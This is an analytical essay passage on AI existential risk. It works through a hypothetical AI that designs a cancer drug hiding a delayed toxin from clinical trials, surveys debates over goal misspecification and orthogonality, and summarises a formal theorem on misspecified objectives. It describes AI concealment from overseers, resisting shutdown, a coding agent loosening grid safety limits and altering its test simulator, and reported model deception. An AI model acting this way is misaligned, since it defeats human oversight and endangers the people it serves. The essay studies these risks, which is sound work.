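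*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) is the largest collection of drug withdrawals. For drugs launched after 1960, the first report of a harmful reaction came a median of four years after launch, and the first withdrawal came a median of ten years after launch. In 31% of cases, at least five years passed before anyone reported a reaction.

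These figures make part of step 6 quite believable. Harmful drugs do pass trials, and some stay on sale for a decade. But in 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, which usually begin with a doctor noticing a problem in a patient. Case reports can expose a harmful drug because most side effects harm some people before others. The drug in the story harms nobody for years and then kills everybody, so doctors would have no early cases to notice. The withdrawal record doesn't support this delayed effect, which depends entirely on the system's ability to make such a compound.

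Other AI systems might catch what the doctors missed. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, told the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that AI already does well at predicting whether a new compound is toxic by comparing it with large libraries of known ones. But a tool trained only on known harms could still miss a new kind. Javorsky also thinks that biology lacks the basic rules that make physics possible to model, and that even covering the Earth in computer chips wouldn't let you simulate one minute of one person's biology. If she's right, this limits the system that designs the poison as much as the one that checks for it. The designing system couldn't reliably predict whether its compound would work in billions of different bodies without testing it, and the tests might expose the plan.

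The number of capable systems matters too. Wiblin thought a single superintelligent machine with a poor instruction could pose a large risk. He also mentions the economist Robin Hanson, who expects machines to overtake people so gradually, and in so many places, that no one actor becomes especially influential. In Hanson's scenario, a rival drug company would have its own systems and a strong commercial reason to look for problems with the world's most popular drug.

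The general argument depends on safeguards failing, but they don't have to be the ones in this scenario. Few products are tested as much as medicines, so Wiblin gave his imaginary system an unusually hard job by choosing a drug. A plan that worked through software or financial markets wouldn't have to pass a clinical trial.

### How many people would take it

Covid-19 vaccines are probably the best real comparison for a product that everyone takes. They reached roughly 70% of the world's population during a pandemic, with governments paying for them and sometimes requiring them. A cancer preventative would have to do better without an emergency. Parents might not give it to small children, and many people would refuse it or be unable to afford it.

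Countries also make their own decisions about drugs. Of the 462 withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in just one country. But the cancer drug would face fewer independent checks than there are countries. Onakpoya and colleagues note that regulators in many African countries mostly license imported products that somebody else has already assessed, so one mistake abroad can carry over to all of them.

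If the drug reached 70% of 8 billion people and killed them all, 5.6 billion people would die and 2.4 billion would be left. At 99% coverage there would be 80 million survivors, about the population of Germany. At 99.9% there would be 8 million. The first deaths would also end sales of the drug, so it couldn't reach anyone else.

Mass death is a much weaker claim than extinction, because evidence that a product could reach most people isn't evidence that it could reach the last 1%. Those people aren't a random sample. They missed the drug for reasons such as living far from a clinic or distrusting medicine, which might also protect them from whatever the system tried next.

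Writers often blur the two claims. Swoboda and colleagues found people on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they propose keeping "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. By that standard, a drug that killed 5.6 billion people would not have caused an existential catastrophe, although it would be by far the worst disaster in history. If the term also covers permanent collapse, whether the drug caused an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors could rebuild.

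This story's ending therefore requires nearly everyone to use the product, but the general argument doesn't, because a system could also harm people who had never bought its product.

### Three repairs

Changing one part of the story at a time shows which parts cause the disaster. The most obvious part to change is the goal. Asking for healthy years of life instead removes the reason to kill everyone.

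The new goal has its own problems, which depend on how the company calculates it. Suppose eight people can each expect 20 more healthy years, and two very ill people can expect none. The average is 16 years, and it rises to 20 if the two ill people die. The total is 160 years whether they live or die, so a system that maximises the total has no reason either to kill them or to keep them alive. It might also confine people to keep them away from alcohol and motorbikes, and if it measured health from medical records, it might change the records.

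These problems partly support Wiblin's view that almost any goal has unintended consequences, but some consequences are worse than others. A system whose goal is healthy years needs living people to have them, so this version can still fail badly without killing nearly everyone.

People in the original story already have several vetoes, so adding another helps less than you might expect. The company could decline to sell the drug, regulators could reject it, and doctors could refuse to prescribe it. They all approve it because the evidence looks good. In the toy calculation above, a veto protects people only to the extent that it raises *q*, the chance of discovery. A manager who reads the system's summary of its own experiments hardly raises *q*, but an independent laboratory with plenty of time might raise it enough to make the deadly plan a bad bet.

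The same problem affects a veto over the system itself. Wiblin answers "why can't we just turn it off?" by saying that an intelligent system would appear to do exactly what people want until it was certain that they couldn't turn it off. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares 2017) treats the suspend button as a problem even for a task as small as filling a cauldron. Switching the cancer system off early means more cancers, so if people press the button only when they're worried, the system has a reason not to worry them.

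The last repair is to let the system propose molecules and do nothing else. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made a similar argument in 2012, when he suggested that people could design AIs as passive tools rather than active agents. Wiblin reports that Karnofsky has since changed his view significantly.

On its own, this restriction barely changes the story. In the original version, the system proposes a compound, and people make it, approve it and swallow it. If the company still judges the system by the number of cancer cases in the world, a poisonous compound would still score very well. Taking away the system's control over experiments would make the poison harder to hide, but wouldn't remove the reason to propose it.

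The repair works much better if the company also narrows the goal. Killing patients years later would not help a system like POLYGON meet its goal, which is to find molecules with certain chemical properties. Its molecules could still have unexpected side effects, but these would be accidental, and drug trials are much better at detecting accidental harm than at detecting a poison designed to pass the trials.

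### Many chances to intervene

Some critics find the whole sequence implausible because people would have many opportunities to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The shortest version they found comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI causing their extinction and turn the computers off. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, though mostly because people might misuse it.

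In a longer argument published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, Blake Richards and three co-authors said that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. They added that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that the world would have a chance to reconsider at each of the many milestones on the way there.

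Swoboda and colleagues turn these remarks into a formal argument. A superintelligence can't threaten humanity until people have passed several checkpoints, including building it, giving it control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to weapons and losing the ability to shut it down. People can intervene at every checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

It's hard to disagree with the conclusion about what people can do, but whether they would do it is a separate question. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after someone builds a superintelligence offer little protection. Such a system could make money in financial markets, manipulate people, hack into whatever it needed and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also become so involved in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

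This reply depends heavily on the definition of a superintelligence. If the term means a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, it follows that people will struggle to contain it. But the reply gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a system, so critics who doubt this can still trust the off switch.

The point about electricity and chips is a stronger objection to some scenarios than to others. A paperclip maker has to keep running as long as there is metal left, so it needs the people who maintain its power supply until it can replace them. The cancer system doesn't need to keep running once the toxin has killed everyone, because there are no more cancers to prevent.

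Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, more promising. But it requires people to recognise that they're about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. AI models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, so experts may not agree about the danger in time. Companies that stand to profit also have a reason to play it down. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab paused. That is decent evidence of how companies respond to a warning from outsiders, but weaker evidence of what they would do after their own system had visibly hurt someone.

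The pharmaceutical company would face the same commercial pressure, since a rival might launch first, but it would also face pressure to save lives. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, as Tristan Harris said in his conversation with Javorsky, so if the drug is as good as it looks, each extra year of testing could mean many deaths that it would have prevented. An executive who demanded another decade of trials because of a danger nobody had seen would struggle to defend the decision to patients.

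The checkpoints become harder to recognise as the software gains autonomy. In Wiblin's story, the staff give it a little more freedom each time, and nobody decides to hand drug research over to a machine. Each decision could be reasonable, and the company might never discuss the overall change.

Concealment then weakens all the remaining checkpoints together, because regulators, doctors and patients mostly rely on the same trials. If the trials miss the toxin, all three groups will probably miss it too, so their chances of failure can't be multiplied as though they were independent.

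A checkpoint that doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions would be more reliable. Governments could let a tenth of the population take the drug for 20 years before offering it to everyone else. If the toxin acted within that time, it would kill hundreds of millions of people but not most of humanity. But if there were no toxin, the other nine-tenths would have gone 20 years without a drug that prevents cancer.

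## Would a highly capable system misread its goal so badly?

Those checkpoints would matter much less if the system simply refused to make the poison, and many critics think it would. They find it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to know that "reduce cancer" doesn't mean "kill the patients". Their objection has four steps:

1. To kill nearly everyone, the system must predict what doctors, regulators and patients will do.
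2. A system that predicts people so well also knows what the company meant by its instruction.
3. A system that knows what the company meant will do what the company meant.
4. Therefore the system won't kill the patients.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about step 3. The cancer-drug scenario already assumes the first two. Its system hides the toxin because it knows people would object, so it hasn't misread anything.

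### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

An early round of this dispute began in 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make machines love people. He suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into far more intelligent machines, which would value that happiness. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces because its hard-wired recogniser counted them as smiles.

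Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet can't "distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face".

Yudkowsky (2006) replied, in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, that Hibbard was imagining a machine that reviews its own program and hands it back if it finds a mistake. He objected that "the AI *is* the code", so any check for mistakes is also code that somebody has to get right.

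He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human face. But telling two things apart is easier than classifying them the way someone else would. A botanist and a cook can both tell a tomato from an apple, but only the botanist classes both as fruit.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky shows that labelled examples alone don't determine which concept a machine learns. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are *N* = 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every possible image into yes or no, so there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts, so after *n* examples 2<sup>*N*−*n*</sup> still fit perfectly. They disagree only about images that nobody has labelled, such as those of molecular smiley faces. Which concept the machine learns depends on its inductive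 bias, meaning its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story he admits may be a legend. Researchers trained a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorted 100 new photos without a mistake. When the Pentagon tried it on other photos, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

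The counting argument is correct, but it applies to every learner, including children, who do learn what a smile is. So it can't show that a machine will learn the wrong concept. Hibbard (2006) made roughly this point in the same email thread, arguing that people mostly agree about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if its training rewarded agreement.

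By then Hibbard had dropped the hard-wiring. He wanted the machine to keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward. He also wanted it to treat a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. The drug company could similarly count every death as a cancer case, so that a toxin that killed people early would make the figures worse.

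Yudkowsky's second objection applies even if the machine learns exactly what Hibbard means by a smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. Once it is powerful enough, it can "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and make copies. Rewarding agreement leads to the same problem, because a powerful machine could mass-produce whatever it counts as agreement. Hibbard's charge of contradiction doesn't answer this objection, because the machine recognises every smile correctly and the mistake was choosing smiles as the goal.

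### Loosemore's infallible machine

In 2014, Loosemore repeated the charge of contradiction, this time about the machine with the dopamine drip. He wrote that if a person proposed rewiring our brains so that we were happiest sitting in bottles, most of us would question their sanity. He found it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it had the same idea.

Loosemore blamed the stories on a type of design he called Canonical Logical AI, which stores facts and goals as explicit statements and picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average score of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities). He said the people who tell the stories also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which no evidence of faulty reasoning can make the machine reconsider a conclusion it has reached. But he argued that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague,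 that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short, so it would be acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it wasn't.

He tests this with an imaginary conversation in which the programmers tell the machine that the drip plan comes from a design error. He says the stories make sense only if the machine answers, "I don't care."

He's right about that, but a machine can give this answer without thinking itself infallible. It can doubt all its beliefs, including its belief that the drip will work, and accept that its designers wanted something else. None of this gives it a reason to change its goal, because a goal isn't a belief that evidence could show to be false. People are in a similar position with evolution. They know that sexual desire exists because it led their ancestors to have children, and they use contraception without feeling they've made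 an error.

Loosemore's better argument is about what he calls checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had approved of the idea but warned that a machine built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them. His objection holds if consulting the programmers first is a rule the machine must follow, while Yudkowsky's warning holds if their satisfaction is a score to maximise, since rewiring them may then be the best available plan.

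Loosemore preferred a design he called Swarm Relaxation, in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Because no single goal statement controls the machine, one badly written statement can't ruin it. He pointed out that no machine of the logical type had reached human-level intelligence, while he counted the roughly seven billion people alive as swarm relaxation intelligences. He also predicted that a badly designed logical machine would detect its own contradiction and rebuild itself on the safer design.

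People are poor evidence that this design is safe, since many of them harm others while fully understanding that their victims object. But Loosemore was right that engineers had other options. Today's language models look more like his swarm than his logical machine, because they spread what they have learned across billions of numbers.

The objection reached a much wider audience through Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which ridicules the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), arguing that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. But the scenarios require only a machine that reliably steers towards some result, as a chess program steers towards checkmate without being alive or having feelings about winning.

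### The orthogonality thesis

The standard reply to all these critics is that a system can know what somebody meant without being motivated to do it. A successful fraudster, for example, knows what his victims want and uses that knowledge to cheat them.

In 2012, Bostrom generalized this reply into the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't restrict its position on the other. There may be exceptions, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

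If the thesis is true, step 3 of the objection is false as a general rule. But the thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a "switcheroo" in which writers defend the possibility and then treat hostile AI as likely. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, trace this move to an extra assumption in the classic arguments, that an AI's goal is a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Companies don't choose goals at random, so anyone who thinks bad goals are likely has to explain how training would produce them.

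Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different problem: the standard argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if each uses a different sense of the word. To escape human control, a machine would need *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

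Müller and Cannon's example is a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, it can work out that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but it can't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. Existing game programs aren't dangerous, partly because they never consider anything outside the game. A program that can consider banks and off switches should also be able to reconsider its goal, as an adult does when letting a child win at chess.

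The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that one kind of intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would. But he argues that it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its current goal is the only one it has. If a machine built to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has.

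He allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the ecosystem goal, and offer 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine complies. The machine should then rewrite its goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also answers the complaint about the Go program. He argues that the program can consider the statement that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the statement is false, and intelligence helps the program reject it. The program may well agree that the killing is bad if "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", but that gives it no reason to act differently.

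Häggström accepts that his argument fails if three contested philosophical claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Even if they were, we might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might replace us with something that could feel more pleasure.

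I think Häggström's argument is convincing for machines with a fixed and explicit final goal, but less so for machines without one. He suggests that people change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. A machine trained on human writing might have equally unclear final goals, and reflection could then change what it pursues, for better or worse.

### Three different failures

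The invented stories run together three failures, and a better understanding of people prevents only some of them.

The simplest way to misread a goal is to take an instruction literally, as the cancer system appears to do. If a system aims to do what the speaker meant, the objection succeeds, because any system that can understand a medical journal can also work out that the company doesn't want patients to die. But if engineers have programmed the system to score outcomes by the number of cancer cases, there is no instruction to interpret, and working out what the engineers meant won't change the score.

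A system can also learn the wrong goal in training. Suppose the company rewards its system only when patients really recover, but every patient who recovers also has less of some protein in their blood. The system may learn to pursue low protein levels. Years later it finds a compound that removes the protein and kills the patient. By then it may understand that the company wanted healthy patients, but its training has already given it a different goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and the objection doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are a similar case, since the machine learned the concept of a smile from examples that didn't establish its limits.

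Finally, a system can harm people as a means to its goal, as Muehlhauser's pi calculator would. A list of questions for the economist Bryan Caplan includes the point that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you" (Econlib, 2016). Understanding the goal better wouldn't prevent this harm, because the system hasn't misunderstood it. The objection would apply here only if the system also cared about everything else its makers wanted, including their own survival.

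The cancer-drug scenario contains at least two of these failures. The toxin results from pursuing the number literally, and the concealment protects the plan. A critic who shows that no modern system would take the instruction so literally has ruled out this reason for producing the toxin, but a system with some other bad goal would still have a reason to hide what it was doing.

### What language models changed

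When Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued in 2006, nobody could give a machine a goal in ordinary English and expect it to interpret the goal correctly. Engineers had to write a score or train a classifier, and both could easily fail to capture what they meant. Language models usually interpret instructions as intended, including the unstated parts, so the crudest stories about machines that take instructions literally look dated.

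It may also make the wrong goal less likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic at the time, points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing. They therefore have concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers train them to behave well. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. The comparison with contraception is therefore weaker for language models than for Yudkowsky's simple classifier.

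Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but he thinks a concept the system already has is more likely to shape its behaviour. He also notes that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He thinks people who count each strange failure as evidence that the problem is hard should also count the many ordinary successes as evidence that it is easier.

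Current models have deceived people and resisted being shut down. Carlsmith thinks they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He hasn't yet seen an especially worrying case of a model turning on people in pursuit of a truly alien long-term goal, though he says this could change fast. These cases are evidence against the paperclip story, but also against the objection, because a model that deceives people to finish a task can understand them perfectly well.

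Salib and Goldstein also think the old picture fits language models badly. In one version of Bostrom's story, a machine has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain of its count, so it turns the whole solar system into equipment for checking. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine Claude or GPT-5 doing this. That is weak evidence, but they also have a reason to expect these models to behave differently. The models learned mostly by imitating people, and people rarely pursue one goal whatever the consequences.

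The same reason makes them cautious about newer systems. Developers now give language models a second stage of training that rewards long chains of reasoning when they reach correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where software can check the result. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that people often find alien. A model that learns from scores rather than human examples may drift from human-like goals. Hibbard's objection wouldn't rule this out, because the model could drift while still understanding English.

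Salib and Goldstein worry about even a thoroughly human-like AI, because humans fight wars. People and AI systems may compete for scarce resources, and each side may attack because it expects the other to, even though nobody has misunderstood an instruction. Their proposed remedy includes letting sufficiently capable systems own property, make contracts and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that both sides would have more to gain from cooperating.

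### How human-like safe motives must be

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods will produce systems with a tangle of strange drives. Carlsmith reads them as expecting that a superintelligence with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something people would find worthless. He suspects that this expectation rests on a more general assumption that an AI's motives have to be exactly right.

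Carlsmith largely accepts this for a system with a long-term *consequentialist objective*, one that scores only outcomes and not the actions that produced them. If such an objective is slightly wrong and a very powerful system pursues it as hard as possible, the result could be terrible. But he doesn't want anyone to build that system. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely, and he thinks their motives can be much stranger without causing a disaster.

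The difference is whether the system judges each action by a rule or by its effect on a total. A person with a strict rule against lying wouldn't tell one lie now to prevent five later, but someone who wanted to minimise the number of lies would. Carlsmith thinks an AI should treat instructions like the strict rule, checking whether each action follows them instead of trying to maximise how often it obeys over its lifetime. It would then let people switch it off, even though it could no longer follow instructions afterwards.

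Loosemore's machine that must consult people first is safe for the same reason, if the rule holds. In the cancer example, a system with a consequentialist objective compares how many cancers remain under each plan and chooses the poison if discovery is unlikely enough. A system with a firm rule against poisoning people never makes that comparison. Its concept of poisoning needs to cover the cases that come up, but it doesn't have to match ours in every odd case.

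This doesn't solve the problem, because people will also want systems that pursue difficult results over years. A business has a harder time making money if it can't break the law, and its rules will likewise limit a system told to make money. If the system searches hard enough, it may find a harmful plan that the rules don't cover. For example, a system told to reduce cancer cases but forbidden to kill might design a drug that makes people infertile, since a smaller population gets fewer cancers.

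Carlsmith proposes combining good motives with limits on what the system can do. Whether it tries to seize power depends on how much it would gain, how strongly it objects to the methods available, how much it fears failure and how content it is with behaving well. He says Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that takeover would have almost no downside for the system, so even a slight wish for more power would be enough. That may be true of a superintelligence, but Carlsmith is mostly interested in the less powerful systems that might help researchers make later ones safe.

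### What each side now concedes

Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument for existential risk, but they accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very serious damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. That is most of what the drug story requires, since a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent in every domain to design a dangerous compound. They also say that they may have missed something and that the stakes justify more research.

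Carlsmith concedes that AI motives may well stay strange, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop systems smarter than us from seizing power. He is just more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work. By his account, they agree with him that an AI that accepts correction is a better near-term target than one with perfect values, but they expect the attempt to fail.

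So the argument has moved from what machines can understand to what training makes them do, and how much time people will have to correct mistakes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break guests' opinions into premises, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions. The two sides disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about present facts.

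The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

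## What mathematical models show about misspecified goals

Carlsmith accepted that a slightly wrong consequentialist objective could be disastrous in a very powerful system. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to prove such claims.

A proof can replace "this could happen" with "this happens whenever these conditions hold". It can't show that a catastrophe will happen, because it contains no observations. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees whenever the triangle lies on a flat surface. The angles of a triangle drawn across an ocean add up to more, because the Earth is curved, but this doesn't refute the theorem. Similarly, people who dispute a theorem about AI usually argue about whether real systems meet its conditions rather than about the algebra. That is easier than arguing about a story with unstated assumptions.

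### Two rewards and a threshold

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who gives an AI system a proxy objective. The system learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy, or plan of action, with the highest average score on that objective. An outcome in this model can be a whole history, such as everything a system observes over many years.

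| Symbol | Meaning | In the cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| *r*<sup>∗</sup> | True reward: how good each outcome is for the designer, from −1 to 1 | Patients live long, healthy lives |
| *r̂* | Proxy reward: the score the system maximises | Fewer cancer cases |
| *V*<sub>0</sub> | Average true reward from the best policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes | The system makes random compounds, which fail in the laboratory |
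| *V̄* | Average true reward when a very capable system maximises the best score chosen without that information | The system remakes the world to suit an arbitrary score |
| *σ̄* | How widely results vary around *V̄* (the standard deviation) | Some arbitrary scores happen to turn out better than others |
| *V*<sup>†</sup> | The catastrophe threshold, set somewhere between *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 and *V*<sub>0</sub> | The worst average result the company could tolerate |
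| *p*<sub>att</sub> | The chance that a capable system could bring about one exact outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest | The chance that one precisely described future turns out to be possible |

A random policy can do better than a random goal, which Marklund and colleagues explain with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there. But a superintelligent robot that maximises the output of a random network does everything it can to produce whatever that network scores highly, and the result may look nothing like the world we know. In this model the danger comes from competence, because an incompetent system can't do much harm.

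The model assumes this gap between *V̄* and *V*<sub>0</sub> and doesn't prove that it exists. It also defines "catastrophe" more broadly than an existential catastrophe, as an average result below *V*<sup>†</sup>, judged by the designer's own wishes, so a catastrophe needn't involve any deaths.

### How much a safe goal has to contain

The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the system is to reach the threshold on average:

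*I*(*r*<sup>∗</sup>; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*<sub>att</sub>) × *D*(*V*<sup>†</sup> ‖ *V̄* + *σ̄*/2)

The left side is the information the two rewards share, in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. *D* measures how different two biased coins are:

*D*(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log<sub>2</sub>(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

Marklund and colleagues also work through a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. This lets them leave out *σ̄*. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, so *V̄* is 0.01, and random policies turn out safely 90% of the time, so *V*<sub>0</sub> is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, *D*(0.5 ‖ 0.01) is about 2.33 bits. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits about what the designer wants.

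The million comes from the designer not knowing which outcomes will be possible. You can picture the outcomes as a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible. The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which one, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest within each group must be safe in about half of the groups. Raising that share from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group, and information about one group doesn't help with any other.

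That is about 0.3 megabytes of information, less than many photographs contain. A designer who taught the system by choosing between pairs of outcomes would still need to make at least 2.33 million choices, because each choice gives at most one bit. If one outcome in a billion were attainable, the minimum amount of information would be about 290 megabytes, but nobody has measured the real figure.

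Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of backup outcomes. But the requirement in the theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking out a safe one takes about seven bits, even if a full description would fill a terabyte. The requirement reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

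Good outcomes might be that rare, since most possible histories, like most possible images, are probably meaningless noise. But a simple rule could exclude most of the noise at once, and the theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others. Under that assumption, a system that learns it would be bad for a toxin to kill everyone on Monday can't infer that it would also be bad on Tuesday.

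A second theorem relaxes this by grouping equally good outcomes together. The minimum then depends on how easily the system can reach some member of a group. If it could reach the easiest group in half of all environments, the minimum in the example would fall from 2.33 million bits to fewer than five. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If so, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

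That is plausible for small groups of futures but not for a group as broad as "most patients are alive in 20 years", because a system that couldn't produce one exact future might easily produce some future in that group. But the futures in a broad group aren't equally good. The patients could be alive and miserable, for example. So the result depends heavily on whether a manageable number of rules can separate tolerable futures from terrible ones. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of this to future work.

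### Applying the theorem to the cancer drug

The phrase "reducing the incidence of cancer" has 32 characters, so at eight bits each it can contain at most 256 bits about what the company wants. This is far less than the numerical example requires. If the phrase were the system's only source of information about the company's wishes, the system would on average do worse than one that made compounds at random.

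A system that has learned from a large amount of human writing could easily exceed a minimum of 2.33 million bits. But its knowledge of people counts toward that minimum only if it shapes the score the system pursues. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a proxy could meet it and still be unsafe.

Loosemore's reader asserted without argument that nobody could prevent every failure by thinking of it first. The theorem gives a reason to believe this, if its conditions hold. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, though they accept that designers can usually fix a failure once they have found it and that no particular bad outcome is inevitable. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them.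 It also has to pass simulated safety tests, so it changes the simulator.

The theorem therefore supports Wiblin's suspicion that almost any goal will have unintended consequences. It doesn't make the toxin, the molecular clock or the failure of the drug trials more plausible, because it assumes that the system can find and carry out the best plan.

### Limiting the system by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the system for moving away from the policies it would use if it had no information. A number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the proxy reward relative to this penalty. When λ is zero, the system chooses at random among those policies, and as λ grows, it gets closer to choosing the policy with the highest proxy reward.

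In the cancer example, imagine 1,000 plans that look equally good to someone who knows nothing. One is the poison, which prevents all cancers and scores 1. Another 99 are good drugs that prevent half of all cancers and score 0.5. The other 900 do nothing and score 0. The penalty makes the chance of choosing each plan proportional to *e*<sup>λ × score</sup>, which gives these results:

| λ | Chance of a good drug | Chance of the poison |
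|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

As optimisation increases, a good drug first becomes more likely, but eventually the poison becomes almost certain. The best value of λ depends on how bad the poison is. A 53.5% chance of a good drug doesn't justify a 6.6% chance of killing nearly everyone, so a sensible company would stop well before λ reaches 5.

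The theorem assumes that some of the know-nothing policies sometimes turn out better than others. It shows that, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some λ let the system do better than *V*<sub>0</sub>. The improvement could be tiny, and the theorem doesn't give the company a way to find the right λ. Developers already use rough versions of this limit when they keep a trained language model close to the original model or stop its training early.

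### Conditions a sceptic can deny

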